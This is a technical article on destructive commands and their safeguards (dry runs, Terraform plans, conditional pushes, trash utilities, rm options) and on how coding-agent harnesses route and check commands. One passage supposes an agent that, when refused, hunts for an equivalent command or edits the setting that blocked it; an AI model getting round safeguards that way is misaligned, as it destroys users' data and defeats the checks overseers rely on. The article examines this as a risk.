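# Command-level safeguards against data loss, and whether coding agents respect them

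## Commands that cannot be undone and the checks built around them

A destructive command deletes or overwrites data or state so that nobody can restore it without a copy stored elsewhere. Most are ordinary tools that programmers use to clear out old files, tidy a project's history, shut down rented servers and remove database records. Programmers usually type them at a command line, where a program called the shell runs each line as soon as the user presses Enter. Because people make mistakes, many tools offer a safer form of the same command, such as one that only lists what would be deleted, or a deletion that the user can reverse for a while. Coding agents, which are language models that write and run commands, now use the same tools, and the same safeguards protect other people's data from their mistakes.

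### How ordinary commands lose data

The usual command for deleting files on Linux is `rm`. The GNU version, which most Linux systems use, ordinarily removes the files a user names without asking for confirmation. By default it prompts only if a file is write-protected and the command's input comes from a terminal, so a program that runs `rm` with no terminal attached gets no prompt. The `-r` option removes directories with everything in them, and `-f` turns off every prompt. GNU's manual describes how even a careful user can lose files by combining the two. A developer keeps a throwaway directory for building software, mounts the home directory inside it for convenience and forgets to unmount it. When the developer later clears the throwaway directory with `rm -rf`, the command also deletes everything in the home directory.

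A deleted file's data may survive for a time. According to the manual entry for *shred*, a GNU program that overwrites files, ordinary deletion removes only the index entry that records a file's location and frees the space for reuse. Recovery programs can sometimes rebuild the entry. But a busy, nearly full drive may reuse the space within seconds, and the user cannot tell whether it has.

Git, which most programmers use to keep the history of their work, stores a project as a chain of saved versions called commits. A branch is a name that points to the latest commit in one line of work, and `git push` sends one person's commits to a server that the team shares. Git's documentation shows how a push could lose a colleague's work, using an example in which two people both start from commit X. The first person adds commit A and pushes it, while the second builds commit B on X, without A. If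 B replaced A at the tip of the shared branch, A would drop out of the history because everyone would then build on B. A plain `git push` therefore rejects the update. `git push --force` makes the update anyway, and the commits it cuts off may no longer belong to any branch on the server, where Git's clean-up command can later delete them. The first person's computer probably still has A, but someone has to notice the loss to restore it from there.

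Infrastructure can also be lost this way. Terraform, a HashiCorp program, creates and removes cloud servers, networks and databases to match a written configuration. HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* removes every object that a configuration manages. Terraform asks for approval by default, but the `-auto-approve` option skips the question, even for deletions, according to HashiCorp's page on the *terraform apply command*. A command can also delete resources without containing the word "destroy". HashiCorp instructs users to remove a single resource by deleting its block from the configuration and running `terraform apply`, the same command that creates resources.

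In SQL, the language of most databases, leaving out one clause can turn a small deletion into a total one. PostgreSQL's `DELETE` removes the rows that match the condition in its `WHERE` clause. `DELETE FROM films WHERE kind <> 'Musical'` deletes every film except the musicals. `DELETE FROM films` is also valid, and it empties the table. PostgreSQL then returns the number of rows deleted, but by then the deletion is permanent unless the caller had already opened a transaction.

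All of these commands are correct, and the tools carry them out exactly. Each can clean up or lose data, depending on things the command does not show, such as a forgotten mount or a colleague's push ten minutes earlier.

### A command's path from the model to the shell

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by running commands and editing files in a loop. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which describes the company's own coding agent, divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* explains that the model calls a tool, receives the result and repeats the process.

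On its own, the model can only produce text. The harness is the program around the model that runs its commands, applies permission rules and returns the results. Anthropic calls Claude Code the harness and Claude the model inside it. Definitions vary slightly. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* counts prompts and context management as part of the harness, while Bui's *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) uses the word only for what happens after the user's first message and calls the assembly before that scaffolding.

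Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean the folder". OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for one of its coding models, gives this as an example of a simple instruction that can involve running `rm -rf`. The harness sends the model the conversation and descriptions of the available tools. The model returns a tool call containing the name of the shell tool and a line of text such as `rm -rf build`, but the folder is still unchanged at this point.

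The harness now compares the line with its permission rules, which are entries in allow or deny lists that tell it to run, refuse or ask about a command. According to Anthropic, Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match. If that is an ask rule, an approver, who may be a person or another model, decides whether to run the command. Some harnesses add other checks. OpenDev, the open-source agent that Bui describes, checks the command for dangerous patterns and lets users install scripts that block a call or rewrite its arguments.

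A command that passes the checks goes to the shell, often inside a sandbox, a set of limits that the operating system enforces on the files and network a command can reach. The default sandbox for OpenAI's Codex, for example, blocks network access and confines edits to the current workspace. If the `build` directory is inside that workspace, these limits will not stop a command from deleting it.

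`rm` itself starts only then, with any checks of its own. When it finishes, the harness passes the output back to the model. A successful `rm` prints nothing unless the caller asked for a list of files, so the model receives little beyond confirmation that the command worked. OpenDev keeps a command's output whole up to 100 characters and summarizes anything longer with a line count, so a safeguard that prints a list can lose detail before the output reaches the model. Refusals also return through the harness. When a user's script blocks a call in OpenDev, the model receives the reason and the loop continues, so the model may stop, ask the user or propose a different command.

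### Five kinds of safeguard

Safeguards around destructive commands fall into five kinds, which differ in when they act and what someone has to do to get them.

| Kind | What it does | When it acts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preview | Reports what a command would change, without changing it | Before the command | A flag (`git push --dry-run`) or a separate command (`terraform plan -destroy`) |
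| Recoverable deletion | Moves data to a trash directory, or marks it as deleted, and keeps it restorable | During the command, in place of the real deletion; the benefit comes afterwards | A different command, or a setting on the database or service |
| Conditional overwrite | Replaces data only if it is still in the state that the caller expected | During the command, at the moment of writing | A flag (`git push --force-with-lease`) |
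| Declared refusal | Rejects a destructive change to something that somebody has protected in advance | During the command, before any data changes | A setting in a configuration file, on a server or with a cloud provider |
| Permission rule | Runs, refuses or asks about a command according to its text | Before the command starts | An entry in the harness's settings |

A preview protects data only if somebody reads it and can tell whether the target is right. It can also go out of date, because a colleague may push or a file may appear between the dry run (a run that reports what a command would do without doing it) and the real one. A conditional overwrite avoids this problem by doing the comparison and the write in the same operation. However, it checks only that the target has not changed since the caller last recorded its state, so it gives no warning if the caller recorded the wrong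 thing or should not be overwriting the target at all.

If deletion is recoverable, nobody needs to foresee the mistake, because the user can restore the data until the trash is emptied or the retention period ends. But this works only for data that the recovery mechanism covers. Claude Code, for instance, takes a snapshot of files before each edit so that the user can rewind. According to Anthropic, rewinding does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless Claude used its editing tools on that file earlier in the conversation. As a result, rewinding may well not restore a folder deleted with `rm -rf build`.

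Declared refusals and permission rules are easy to confuse because both are set in advance to block actions. A declared refusal is attached to the resource it protects, and the tool or service checks it whichever command triggered the action. A permission rule is part of the harness and matches the name of a tool and a pattern in its arguments. The difference matters for a command like `terraform apply`, which can build a server or, after an edit to the configuration, destroy one. A permission rule that matches only the command will treat both cases the same way.

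A confirmation prompt only passes the decision to whoever is there to answer, so it does not count as a sixth kind of check. `rm -i` asks about every file, and `rm -I` asks once if the command names more than three files or removes directories recursively. `terraform apply` shows a preview and waits for a yes. If interactive input is disabled, Terraform treats the missing answer as a no and the operation fails. HashiCorp suggests that automated systems save a plan and then apply the saved file. The plan is Terraform's computed list of the infrastructure changes it would make, and Terraform treats passing the file as approval. For a coding agent, the corresponding prompt is usually the one the harness sends to its approver.

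### Optional and enforced safeguards

Another division cuts across the five kinds. An optional safeguard acts only if the caller, meaning the person or agent that writes the command, chooses it. An enforced safeguard acts whether or not the caller wants it. Two Git commands show the difference:

```
git push --force-with-lease origin feature
git push --force origin feature
```

`git push --force` and `git push --force-with-lease` can both replace a branch on the server with the caller's version. If a colleague has pushed a commit that the caller's copy of Git has not yet recorded, `--force` removes that commit from the branch, while `--force-with-lease` fails because the branch is no longer where the caller's record puts it. Git does not require the longer flag, so the check protects the branch only when the caller chooses to use it.

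If the server's administrator has turned on `receive.denyNonFastForwards`, the server rejects any update that would remove commits from a branch. Such an update then fails with either `--force` or `--force-with-lease`, and the latter fails even when no colleague has touched the branch. Git's documentation states that forcing a push does not override a server configured to deny it, so this protection does not depend on which option the caller chooses or remembers to type.

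An enforced safeguard protects only against the operations it covers. The setting applies to updates to a branch. Git allows deletions and creations unless something else forbids them, and a separate setting, `receive.denyDeletes`, forbids deletions. On a server with only the first setting, a caller could delete `feature` and push a new branch under the same name, and the colleague's commit would still be lost. An enforced safeguard can also depend on a file that the caller can edit, so it works only if the caller leaves the file alone.

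Many defaults fall between enforced and optional safeguards. A plain `git push` won't drop commits, and `rm -r` won't remove the root directory, which holds every file on the system. Like enforced safeguards, these protections apply without the caller requesting them, but a caller who knows the flag can override them, using `--force` for Git and `--no-preserve-root` for `rm`.

This division raises two questions about coding agents. The first is whether they use the optional safeguards when nobody has told them to. For example, an agent rewriting a branch can choose `--force-with-lease` over `--force`, and an agent running a teardown can run the preview first. Whether it does so depends on the model's habits and on how well it weighs a risk that the task description does not mention.

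The second question is whether agents accept the enforced safeguards. An agent whose command is refused can report the refusal and wait, or find a way to finish the task that leaves the protected data alone. It can also look for another command with the same effect, or change the setting that blocked it. An agent could do well on one question and badly on the other, because an agent that initially chooses the careful flag may still try to get around a refusal.

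## Previewing a command: dry runs and plans

Tools differ in how much work they do to produce a preview. GNU `make` only prints the commands it would run, while Terraform contacts the cloud provider and computes each change.

### How tools produce a preview

`make` builds software by running shell commands that a developer has grouped into recipes in a makefile. According to GNU's *Instead of Executing Recipes*, `make -n` prints the recipes that would bring the requested files up to date but does not execute them. The reader has to work out what the commands would do. If the recipe for `make clean` contains `rm -rf build`, then `make -n clean` prints that line but does not list the contents of `build`.

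Even with `-n`, GNU Make runs any recipe line that begins with a plus sign or contains `$(MAKE)`, the variable a makefile uses to start another `make` in a subdirectory. This lets the second `make` print its own recipes. But the shell receives the whole line, so a recipe line such as `rm -rf old && $(MAKE) -C docs` deletes the `old` directory during the dry run. `make -n` also runs any recipe that updates a makefile included by the main one.

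`git clean` deletes untracked files from the project directory, which Git cannot restore because they are not in its history. With `-n`, the command lists the files it would delete without deleting them. By default, it also requires `-f` to delete anything, although a user can turn this requirement off with the setting `clean.requireForce`.

Kubernetes runs software on a group of machines called a cluster. Users control the cluster with `kubectl`, a program that sends requests to the cluster's API server. Kubernetes' *kubectl delete* documentation describes two kinds of dry run. With `--dry-run=client`, `kubectl` only prints the object it would send. With `--dry-run=server`, `kubectl` submits the request, and the server processes it without storing the result.

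Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019) describes how the server handles a dry-run request. The server fills in default values, validates the object and passes it through the admission controllers, which are checks inside the cluster that can alter or reject a request. It then returns the finished object to the user. A client-side dry run skips the server's validation. In Kubernetes' example, only the server validates the names of custom resources (object types that a cluster's users have added), so a client-side dry run accepts a bad name.

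The server can also compare the request with what the cluster already contains. Kubernetes' design document *KEP-576* (2018) specifies that a trial request to create an object that already exists, or to update one that does not, returns the same error as a real request. Some admission controllers call outside programs, known as webhooks, which could have side effects. If a webhook's author has not declared that it supports dry runs, the server rejects the whole trial request, and the caller gets no preview even though the real command might succeed.

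PowerShell, Microsoft's command-line shell, has a standard preview switch called `-WhatIf`, but each command has to implement it. The command's author declares support for the switch and calls a function named `ShouldProcess` before each action that changes something. Under `-WhatIf`, PowerShell prints a description of the action and the function returns false, so the command skips the action. If the author forgets the call before a line that deletes files through an outside program, that line deletes the files even under `-WhatIf`.

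### What terraform plan computes

Terraform keeps a record, called the state, of which real object belongs to which block of the configuration. HashiCorp's *terraform plan command* describes planning in three steps. Terraform first reads the current condition of every object it manages and updates the state. It then compares the state with the configuration and notes the differences. Finally, it proposes actions that would make the real objects match the configuration.

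HashiCorp's *Planning Behaviors*, a document for Terraform's own developers, explains how the comparison determines each action. If a block has no recorded object, Terraform proposes to create one. If a recorded object no longer has a block, Terraform proposes to delete it. If both exist but differ, Terraform proposes to update the object.

An update can still turn into a deletion. Terraform sends the proposed update to the provider, a plugin that connects it to a particular cloud service. If the update changes an attribute that can't be changed on an existing object, the provider reports this and Terraform converts the update into a replacement, which deletes the old object and creates a new one, by default in that order. Terraform also plans to replace an object if an earlier attempt to create it failed partway.

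HashiCorp notes in its support pages that a planned change to one resource leads to planned changes in the resources that refer to it. A plan may therefore include changes to parts of the configuration that nobody has edited.

The printed plan does not include everything Terraform found in the first step. According to IBM, which owns HashiCorp, Terraform used to report every change that someone had made outside Terraform, but newer versions report only those that bear directly on something Terraform proposes to modify. This makes plans shorter, but a plan that reports no outside changes does not show that nobody has touched the infrastructure.

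### A small edit that replaces a resource

HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan* contains a worked example. Its configuration creates a server and several random names, one of which is `more-swan`. The user changes one input of the module that generates the names, replacing the fixed text `secret` with a variable, and runs `terraform plan` again. In shortened form, Terraform prints:

```
-/+ resource "random_pet" "server" {
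    ~ id = "more-swan" -> (known after apply)
    ...
    ~ keepers = { # forces replacement
    ...
Plan: 1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy.
```

The last line counts the replacement twice, as one addition and one destruction. "0 to change" means only that Terraform will not modify any object in place, and it could falsely reassure a hurried reader. The number to destroy matters most for data loss. An unrelated creation and deletion would produce the same line, so the reader has to look at the entries above it to identify a replacement.

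In this entry, the symbol `-/+` means that Terraform will destroy the object and then create a replacement. A `~` marks each attribute that will change. The comment "forces replacement" appears next to `keepers`, the attribute that Terraform cannot update in place. The `id` line shows that the old name will disappear and that the new one will not be available until Terraform has created the object.

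The replacement in the tutorial is harmless because the resource is only a random name. If the resource were a database, the plan could show the same symbols and totals when Terraform was going to delete the database and create an empty one in its place. A setting called `prevent_destroy` can make Terraform reject such a plan, but only if it is already in the configuration.

In a second example from HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle*, the user moves a web server from port 8080 to port 80 by editing its startup script, which also forces a replacement. The user has set `create_before_destroy`, so the symbol is `+/-` and Terraform builds the new server before it removes the old one, which avoids downtime. In the sample run, creating the new server took 74 seconds and destroying the old one took 41. Terraform does not copy anything from the old server, however, so files stored only there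 would still be lost.

### When the real run is a different command

A preview describes the exact command that produced it, run from the directory where the caller ran it. Callers often change more than the dry-run flag when they go on to the real command. In Git, for example:

```
git clean -n
git clean -fdx
```

The first command does not look inside untracked directories, because Git requires `-d` for that. The second deletes those directories, along with ignored files, which Git leaves alone unless the caller adds `-x`. Ignored files are those that developers have told Git not to track. Many are build products that can be regenerated, but others hold local settings and passwords. A correct preview of the second command would be `git clean -ndx`, which replaces `-f` with `-n` and keeps the other flags.

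The preview also depends on the directory it is run from. `git clean` works downwards from the current directory, so a preview run inside `docs` lists only files in `docs`. If the caller then runs the real command from the top of the project, Git searches the whole project.

Terraform also reads its configuration from the current directory. Its commands act only on the selected workspace, according to HashiCorp's *Terraform workflow for provisioning infrastructure*. A workspace is a separate set of records for the same configuration, and teams may use one for testing and another for production. A plan made in the test workspace does not show what the production workspace would lose. Different input variables can also change the result. For example, a configuration might create three servers when `env` is `staging` and thirty when it is `prod`. If the caller adds `-refresh=false` to save time,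 Terraform skips the first planning step, which can make the plan incomplete or wrong.

Kubernetes' *KEP-3895* (2023) reports that a user deleted the wrong resources by leaving one letter out of a command. The user wanted to delete all the persistent volume claims (requests for storage, abbreviated `pvc`) in one namespace, a named section of the cluster, but typed `pv`, which stands for the storage volumes themselves. Volumes do not belong to any namespace, so `kubectl` deleted every one in the cluster. A dry run with the same typo could have revealed the mistake by listing volumes instead of claims, but it would not have helped if the user had spelled the dry run correctly and then mistyped the real command.

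Tools can avoid this problem by combining the preview and the real run in one command. `terraform apply` without a saved plan does this, and so does `kubectl delete` with the `-i` option, which *KEP-3895* introduced. Each shows what it will do and waits for confirmation, so the user doesn't have to retype the command.

### Changes between the preview and the run

Even when the command stays the same, a build could write new files into a directory after `git clean -n` has listed its contents, and the real run would delete those files too.

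HashiCorp calls an unsaved plan a speculative plan. Suppose a developer runs `terraform plan`, sees one new server and approves of it. The developer then downloads a colleague's latest configuration edits and runs `terraform apply -auto-approve`. Terraform computes a new plan instead of using the one the developer read, and carries it out before anyone can review it. The new plan may include a deletion from the colleague's edits. HashiCorp advises users to check the final plan again before applying it. The developer could have done so at the approval prompt, which `-auto-approve` skips.

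Saving the plan narrows the gap:

```
terraform plan -out=tfplan
terraform show tfplan
terraform apply tfplan
```

The first command writes the plan to a file, the second prints it for review and the third carries out the actions in it. The file contains the full configuration, the planned values and the options the caller used. HashiCorp does not let the caller add planning options when applying the file, because it already contains the resulting decisions. The caller therefore cannot review a plan made with one set of variables and then apply it with another.

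A saved Terraform plan file stores secrets as plain text, including those Terraform hides on screen, so HashiCorp warns users never to commit it to version control. Passing the file to `terraform apply` counts as approval, so users have to review the plan first. A sample at the end of HashiCorp's planning tutorial shows an approval prompt for a saved destroy plan, which contradicts the tutorial's own note and the manual for `terraform apply`.

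Terraform refuses to apply a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure, called the state, has changed since planning. In the forum thread *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a user named apparentlymart explained how Terraform checks this. Each version of the state has a lineage, which identifies the series of versions it belongs to, and a serial, a number that rises with each new version. Terraform copies both values into the plan file. When someone applies the file, Terraform fetches the latest state and checks that both values match exactly. A different serial produces the error "Saved plan is stale", and a different lineage produces a similar error about a plan that does not match the state.

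This check resembles a conditional overwrite, but it compares Terraform's records, not the infrastructure itself. HashiCorp's workflow guide therefore says that users can apply a saved plan even if the configuration or the real infrastructure has changed since it was saved. Suppose a team saves a plan at noon to replace a database and applies it at five. Customers have placed orders all afternoon, but orders stored in the database do not change Terraform's state. The serial still matches, so Terraform deletes the database, including the afternoon's orders.

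The check can also fail when nothing important has changed. In *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, apparentlymart points out that some commands modify only the state, such as `terraform import`, which adds an existing object to Terraform's records. Running one makes every earlier plan stale. Applying a plan also changes the state, so a plan that fails halfway cannot be applied again. A user reported this problem in *Terraform show and Saved plan is stale (while apply is running)* after an apply failed, and found that `terraform show` would not display the old plan file either.

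The remedy for a stale plan is to make a new one and read it. Apparentlymart suggests printing the old and new plans as text and comparing them, if the installed version of Terraform can still open the old file. A script can also get past the error by making a new plan and immediately applying it, but then nobody has approved the actions it takes.

Terraform sometimes detects a mismatch only during the apply. *Terraform reports an "inconsistent final plan" if a templatefile changes* describes a case in which a user removed a worker machine, which changed a generated file after planning, and Terraform stopped with an error. However, an error partway through an apply does not undo the steps Terraform has already completed.

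`kubectl delete -i` handles the delay differently. Kubernetes gives every object a random identifier, and after the user confirms, `kubectl` deletes only objects whose identifiers were in the preview. An object created while the user is reading the preview survives, even if it has the same name as one on the list. But `kubectl` does not check whether a listed object has changed. According to the command's manual, an update submitted at the moment of a deletion is lost along with the object.

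### Effects that the preview leaves out

Some previews do not show everything the command will trigger. For example, `git push --dry-run` does everything except send the updates. Because the server never receives them, it cannot apply its own restrictions or run its hooks, which are scripts that Git starts at set points. A push that passes the dry run can still fail or trigger a script that the preview did not show.

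Terraform's plans similarly don't show the effects of provisioners, which are scripts that Terraform runs when it creates or destroys a resource. HashiCorp's *Provisioners* explains that a plan cannot model them because they could take any action. A provisioner that runs before a server is destroyed might delete the server's entry from a shared list or wipe a shared directory. In either case, the plan would count one resource to destroy.

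The missing effect can also be protective. For example, a provisioner may copy a database to a safe place before Terraform destroys it. HashiCorp's *Use provisioners to perform post-apply operations* describes several situations in which such a script does not run. If a user removes the entire resource block from the configuration, the script is removed too, and Terraform destroys the database without copying it. The script also does not run under `create_before_destroy`. The plan's total is the same with or without the backup, so the reader has to know these rules to notice the danger.

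In Kubernetes, deleting one object often deletes others, because the cluster's controllers (programs that continually adjust the cluster to match what users have requested) remove the objects that depended on it. By default, `kubectl delete` leaves these further deletions to run in the background. Deleting namespaces is the extreme case. *[RFC] Protecting users of kubectl delete*, written by the tool's maintainers, points out that deleting all namespaces deletes essentially everything in the cluster, and gives the example of a single command that deletes a namespace called `prod-backup`.

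A dry run does not show these consequences. According to the documentation for Knative, an extension to Kubernetes, controllers take no action during a server-side dry run and the cluster does not contact external systems. A dry run of deleting the `prod-backup` namespace can therefore confirm that the server would accept the request, but it does not list the backups inside. The caller has to list them with a separate command.

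### Reading the output

The following line includes a dry run but offers no protection:

```
git clean -nd && git clean -fd
```

When `&&` joins a Git dry run to the actual deletion, the shell runs the deletion if the dry run succeeds, and the dry run succeeds whether it lists no files or a month of uncommitted work. If a coding agent sends both commands as one tool call, the harness returns the list to the model only after Git has deleted the files. `terraform plan && terraform apply -auto-approve` has the same flaw. To benefit from the preview, the agent has to run it as a separate call and read the result before choosing the next command.

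The reader also needs an idea of what the output should contain. `git clean -nd` reports an untracked directory on a single line, such as `Would remove results/`, however many files are in it. The line is the same whether the directory holds yesterday's test output or the only copy of an experiment. Terraform likewise prints the name of a database but not the value of its contents. A reader who does not know what the target holds has to look inside it or ask someone.

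`kubectl delete -i` lists every object it will delete, then asks once for confirmation. Its designers decided against asking about each object because that would become tedious, and against a "yes to all" answer because it would have let users approve deletions they had not seen. The option accepts an answer only from a terminal, so it does not help a program that runs without one.

A script can check part of a plan automatically. With `-detailed-exitcode`, `terraform plan` returns 0 if there is nothing to change, 1 after an error and 2 if there are changes. A script can use this code to stop and ask for human review, but 2 could mean a new server or a deleted database. The machine-readable version of a saved plan is more precise because it lists the actions for each resource. For the random name in HashiCorp's example, it lists `delete` and `create`, with the reason `replace_because_cannot_update`.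 A team could have a script reject every plan that contains a `delete` until a person approves it. This would catch the replaced database in a plan of several hundred entries, but not the shared directory that a provisioner wipes, because Terraform doesn't list that deletion.

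## Moving files to the trash instead of deleting them

A trash utility moves a file to a holding directory, where it stays until somebody erases it. A user who misreads a preview and removes the wrong file can therefore still recover it.

### Removing a name or changing it

On Linux, a directory is a list of names, each pointing to a file whose contents are stored elsewhere on the disk. `rm` removes the name. According to *unlink(2)*, the manual page for the system call that `rm` uses, the system frees the space only once the file has no other name and no program has it open.

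A trash utility moves a file instead of deleting it, using an operation that *rename(2)* describes as changing a file's name or location. The contents stay in place on the disk and still have a name, so the system does not reuse the space.

A trash system has to record where each file came from so that it can be put back later. Linux desktops once did this in different ways. While reworking the trash in KDE, one of the main Linux desktops, Faure (2004) asked other desktop developers in *Trash mechanism* whether they wanted a common standard. The resulting FreeDesktop.org Trash specification (Ramendik, Faure and colleagues, 2014) lets one program restore or erase what another has trashed.

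### One file through the trash

Suppose a user called Ana trashes `/home/ana/project/notes.txt` with `trash-put`, one of five commands in the trash-cli package. PyPI's *trash-cli* page, which holds the package's documentation, states that it uses the same trash as the KDE, GNOME and XFCE desktops. Ana's trash is normally at `~/.local/share/Trash`, and it contains two subdirectories, `files` and `info`. After the command, they hold:

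```
files/notes.txt
info/notes.txt.trashinfo
```

The second file is a short text record:

```
[Trash Info]
Path=/home/ana/project/notes.txt
DeletionDate=2026-10-05T14:20:00
```

The specification requires the utility to create this record before it moves the file. If the utility crashes between the two steps, `notes.txt` is still in its original place, and the only leftover is a stray record. If the file were moved first, a crash could leave it in the trash with no record of its original location.

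Creating the record also reserves the name. The utility has the system create the record only if no file with that name exists, and picks another name if that fails. Ana can therefore trash a `notes.txt` from every project she owns without one replacing another. Because the names in `files` may differ from the originals, the specification forbids programs to work out the original name from them, and programs have to read the `Path` line instead.

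A trashed directory goes into `files` with its contents and gets a single record. According to the specification, it is easiest to restore or erase the directory as a whole.

To get the file back, Ana runs `trash-restore`, which prints a numbered list of trashed files with their dates and original paths, then waits for a number. A coding agent would have to supply that number as input. `trash-restore` then moves the file back to its original path.

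`trash-empty` erases everything in the trash, and `trash-empty 7` erases only what has been there for more than seven days. The trash-cli documentation includes a line that schedules a daily run with a 30-day limit. It also describes `trash-rm`, which erases only the trashed files that match a pattern. Files erased by any of these commands are as hard to recover as files deleted with `rm`.

An agent that knows where the trash is might try to do all this with `mv notes.txt ~/.local/share/Trash/files/`. That command writes no record, and it can overwrite a file of the same name already there. Another trash tool's documentation on npm, the JavaScript package index, similarly says that trashing a file involves more than moving it into a particular directory.

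### Files on another disk

Moving a file to the trash by renaming it is quick because the system changes only directory entries, not the file's contents. A 40-gigabyte dataset takes about as long to move as a one-line note. For a large directory, renaming can be faster than `rm`, which has to find and remove every file inside. *The “trash” Command* (2025) quotes the developer Benjamin Esham, who recommends the trash for this reason when clearing the build products of Xcode, Apple's programming tool. Deleting the files may still take time later, when the user empties the trash.

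A rename works only within one mounted file system, usually one disk or partition. Otherwise it fails with an error listed in Debian's *rename.2*. To move the dataset from an external drive to the trash in Ana's home directory, a utility would have to copy all 40 gigabytes and then delete the original. Copying can also change who owns a file, because ordinary users cannot create files that belong to someone else.

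The specification lets a utility avoid the copy by keeping a separate trash on the other disk. The utility first looks for a directory called `.Trash` at the top of that disk, which an administrator has to create. The directory must not be a symbolic link, and it must have the "sticky bit", a permission setting that stops users from removing each other's files. If the directory passes these checks, Ana's files go into a subdirectory named after her numeric user ID. If it is missing or fails, the utility creates a directory such as `.Trash-1000`, where 1000 is her ID. In either case, the trashed files stay on the disk when she unplugs it.

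If neither directory is usable, the utility has to copy the file to the home trash or refuse the request. When it refuses, Ramendik and colleagues require it to warn the user clearly and forbid it to erase the file without confirmation. A script that responds to any error from `trash-put` by running `rm` would bypass this protection.

### gio trash and the macOS command

GNOME, another common Linux desktop, has its own command, `gio trash`. According to Arch Linux's *gio* manual page, `--list` shows what is in the trash, `--restore` puts a file back and recreates its original directory if necessary, and `--empty` erases everything in it. The similarly named `gio remove` deletes files irreversibly. According to the same page, some file systems have no trash.

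A file moved to the trash may not be restorable with the same tool. In the GNOME forum thread *URGENT*, a user trashed a directory of scripts, but `gio trash --list` and `gio trash --restore` both failed with "Operation not supported". The files were not in the usual trash directory, although trash-cli could list them. The user blamed the terminal inside the VS Code editor, but another user had no trouble there, and the thread closed without an explanation. Coding agents often work in such terminals, so it makes sense to test trashing and restoring an unimportant file first.

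Current versions of macOS include a `trash` command, which Apple's *TRASH(8)* (2023) dates to macOS 15.0. An earlier edition of the manual apparently gave macOS 14, but a reader of *The “trash” Command* tested two releases of macOS 14 and didn't find the command in either. The command moves files and directories to the user's trash folder and has no option to list, restore or erase them.

Older tools are available for earlier systems. Rantakari explains in *Trash* that his program uses Finder, the macOS file manager, to move files because the "put back" feature works only for files that Finder has trashed. A commenter on *The "trash" Command* asked whether Apple's new program supports the feature, but got no answer.

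### What the trash leaves unprotected

Trashing a file frees no space, so if a user asks an agent to make room on a full disk and the agent trashes 50 gigabytes of old logs, the disk will still be full. The obvious next step is to run `trash-empty`, which also erases everything the user trashed earlier and might still want. The specification mentions anecdotal reports of people who stored important documents in the trash and lost them this way.

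Many servers and container images have no trash command, since these tools usually come with a desktop or have to be installed separately. (A container is an isolated environment for running software, which people often create for one task and then discard.) Installing trash-cli in a container is only a partial solution, because a home trash inside the container disappears when somebody removes the container.

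A project folder that the user shares into the container is usually a separate mount, so by the rules above its trash may be a directory like `.Trash-1000` at the top of the project. Git treats this directory as untracked, so `git clean -fd` can delete it along with other untracked files.

The trash also doesn't protect a file whose contents are erased or overwritten in place. If someone runs `sort data.csv > data.csv` to sort a file, the shell empties `data.csv` before `sort` can read it. The file itself is never deleted, so no trash utility is involved. Copying one file over another also destroys the old contents without moving them to the trash, as does `trash-restore --overwrite`, which replaces any file that now has the restored file's name.

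### The checks in rm itself

Where there is no trash, several `rm` options reduce the chance of an accident. Each guards against a different mistake, but none makes a deletion recoverable.

| Option | Mistake it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| `-i` | One wrong file in a short list | A habitual "yes" to every question |
| `-I` | A pattern that matches far more than the user meant, or an unintended recursive deletion | Up to three wrong files, if the command is not recursive |
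| `--preserve-root` | A stray space after a slash, as in `rm -rf / tmp/junk` | `rm -rf /*`, or any directory below the root |
| `--one-file-system` | A forgotten mount inside the directory | A mount from the same file system |
| `--preserve-root=all` | Naming a mounted disk itself as the target | Anything on the same file system as its parent directory |

The `-I` option helps when a user types `rm * .o` instead of `rm *.o`, because the extra space makes the command apply to every ordinary file in the directory. With `-I`, `rm` asks once whether to go ahead, and a user who expected to remove two files can notice the much larger number in the question. The manual page, *rm(1)*, describes this as less intrusive than `-i` while still protecting against most mistakes. With `-i`, `rm` would ask about each file, and the user might well stop reading the questions.

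GNU's *Treating / specially* gives the example of `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, in which the user meant to delete one temporary directory but a stray space makes the command name the root directory as well. By default, `rm` refuses to remove the root, which catches this mistake but does not stop `rm -rf /*`. The shell replaces that pattern with the names of the directories under the root before `rm` starts, so the root itself is not among the arguments.

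A later `-f` cancels an earlier `-i` or `-I`, so a user who has aliased `rm` to `rm -i` gets no prompt from `rm -rf`. Prompts can also mislead an agent that checks only the exit status. If the harness supplies no input, `rm -i` skips the file and, according to GNU, does not count this as a failure, so the agent would conclude that the file was gone.

### The dispute over aliasing rm

People who mean to use the trash still type `rm` out of habit. One remedy is an alias, a shell setting that replaces one command with another, so that typing `rm` runs `trash-put`. The University of Virginia's *Tip on safe removal* teaches computer science students a version of this. Two software listings, ManKier's *Package trash-cli* and FSF's *Command Line Trash*, say that `rm` can be made to run trash-cli.

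Trash-cli's author used to think that aliasing `rm` to `trash-put` was a good idea, but he has changed his mind. He writes in the documentation on PyPI that the two commands accept similar input but behave differently. For example, `rm` refuses to remove a directory without `-r`, while `trash-put` takes it without any option. With the alias, someone who types `rm results`, thinking that `results` is a file, would move the whole directory to the trash instead of getting an error.

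A compatible program can fix this. Ecosyste.ms' *rmtrash* describes a wrapper around `trash-put` that follows the rules of GNU `rm` and `rmdir`, and suggests using it as an alias. Gomi, a trash tool listed on pkg.go.dev, accepts `-r` and `-f`, and its instructions include the alias.

The other disagreement is over whether aliasing `rm` to a trash command breaks scripts. In *How not to rm yourself*, Sorhus calls `rm` inherently dangerous and links to a guide that recommends a trash command. The guide, in a copy on GitHub, advises against the alias because it would break third-party scripts that rely on `rm`. This objection is weaker than it looks because Bash, the most common Linux shell, uses aliases only in interactive sessions, as the trash-cli documentation points out. An ordinary script therefore still runs the real `rm`.

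Aliasing `rm` to a compatible wrapper still leaves the problem of habit, because someone who has used the alias for a year may type `rm -rf` without much thought on a server that lacks it. Trash-cli's author suggests an alias for `rm` that prints a reminder and fails, which trains the user to type the trash command instead. Typing `\rm` bypasses the alias when the user really wants to delete.

### Steering a coding agent to the trash

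Because of the rule about interactive sessions, an alias may not protect files from an agent's commands. If the harness runs each command in a non-interactive Bash shell, the user's alias has no effect, and `rm` deletes the file. A user who relies on the alias could easily assume that it also applies to the agent.

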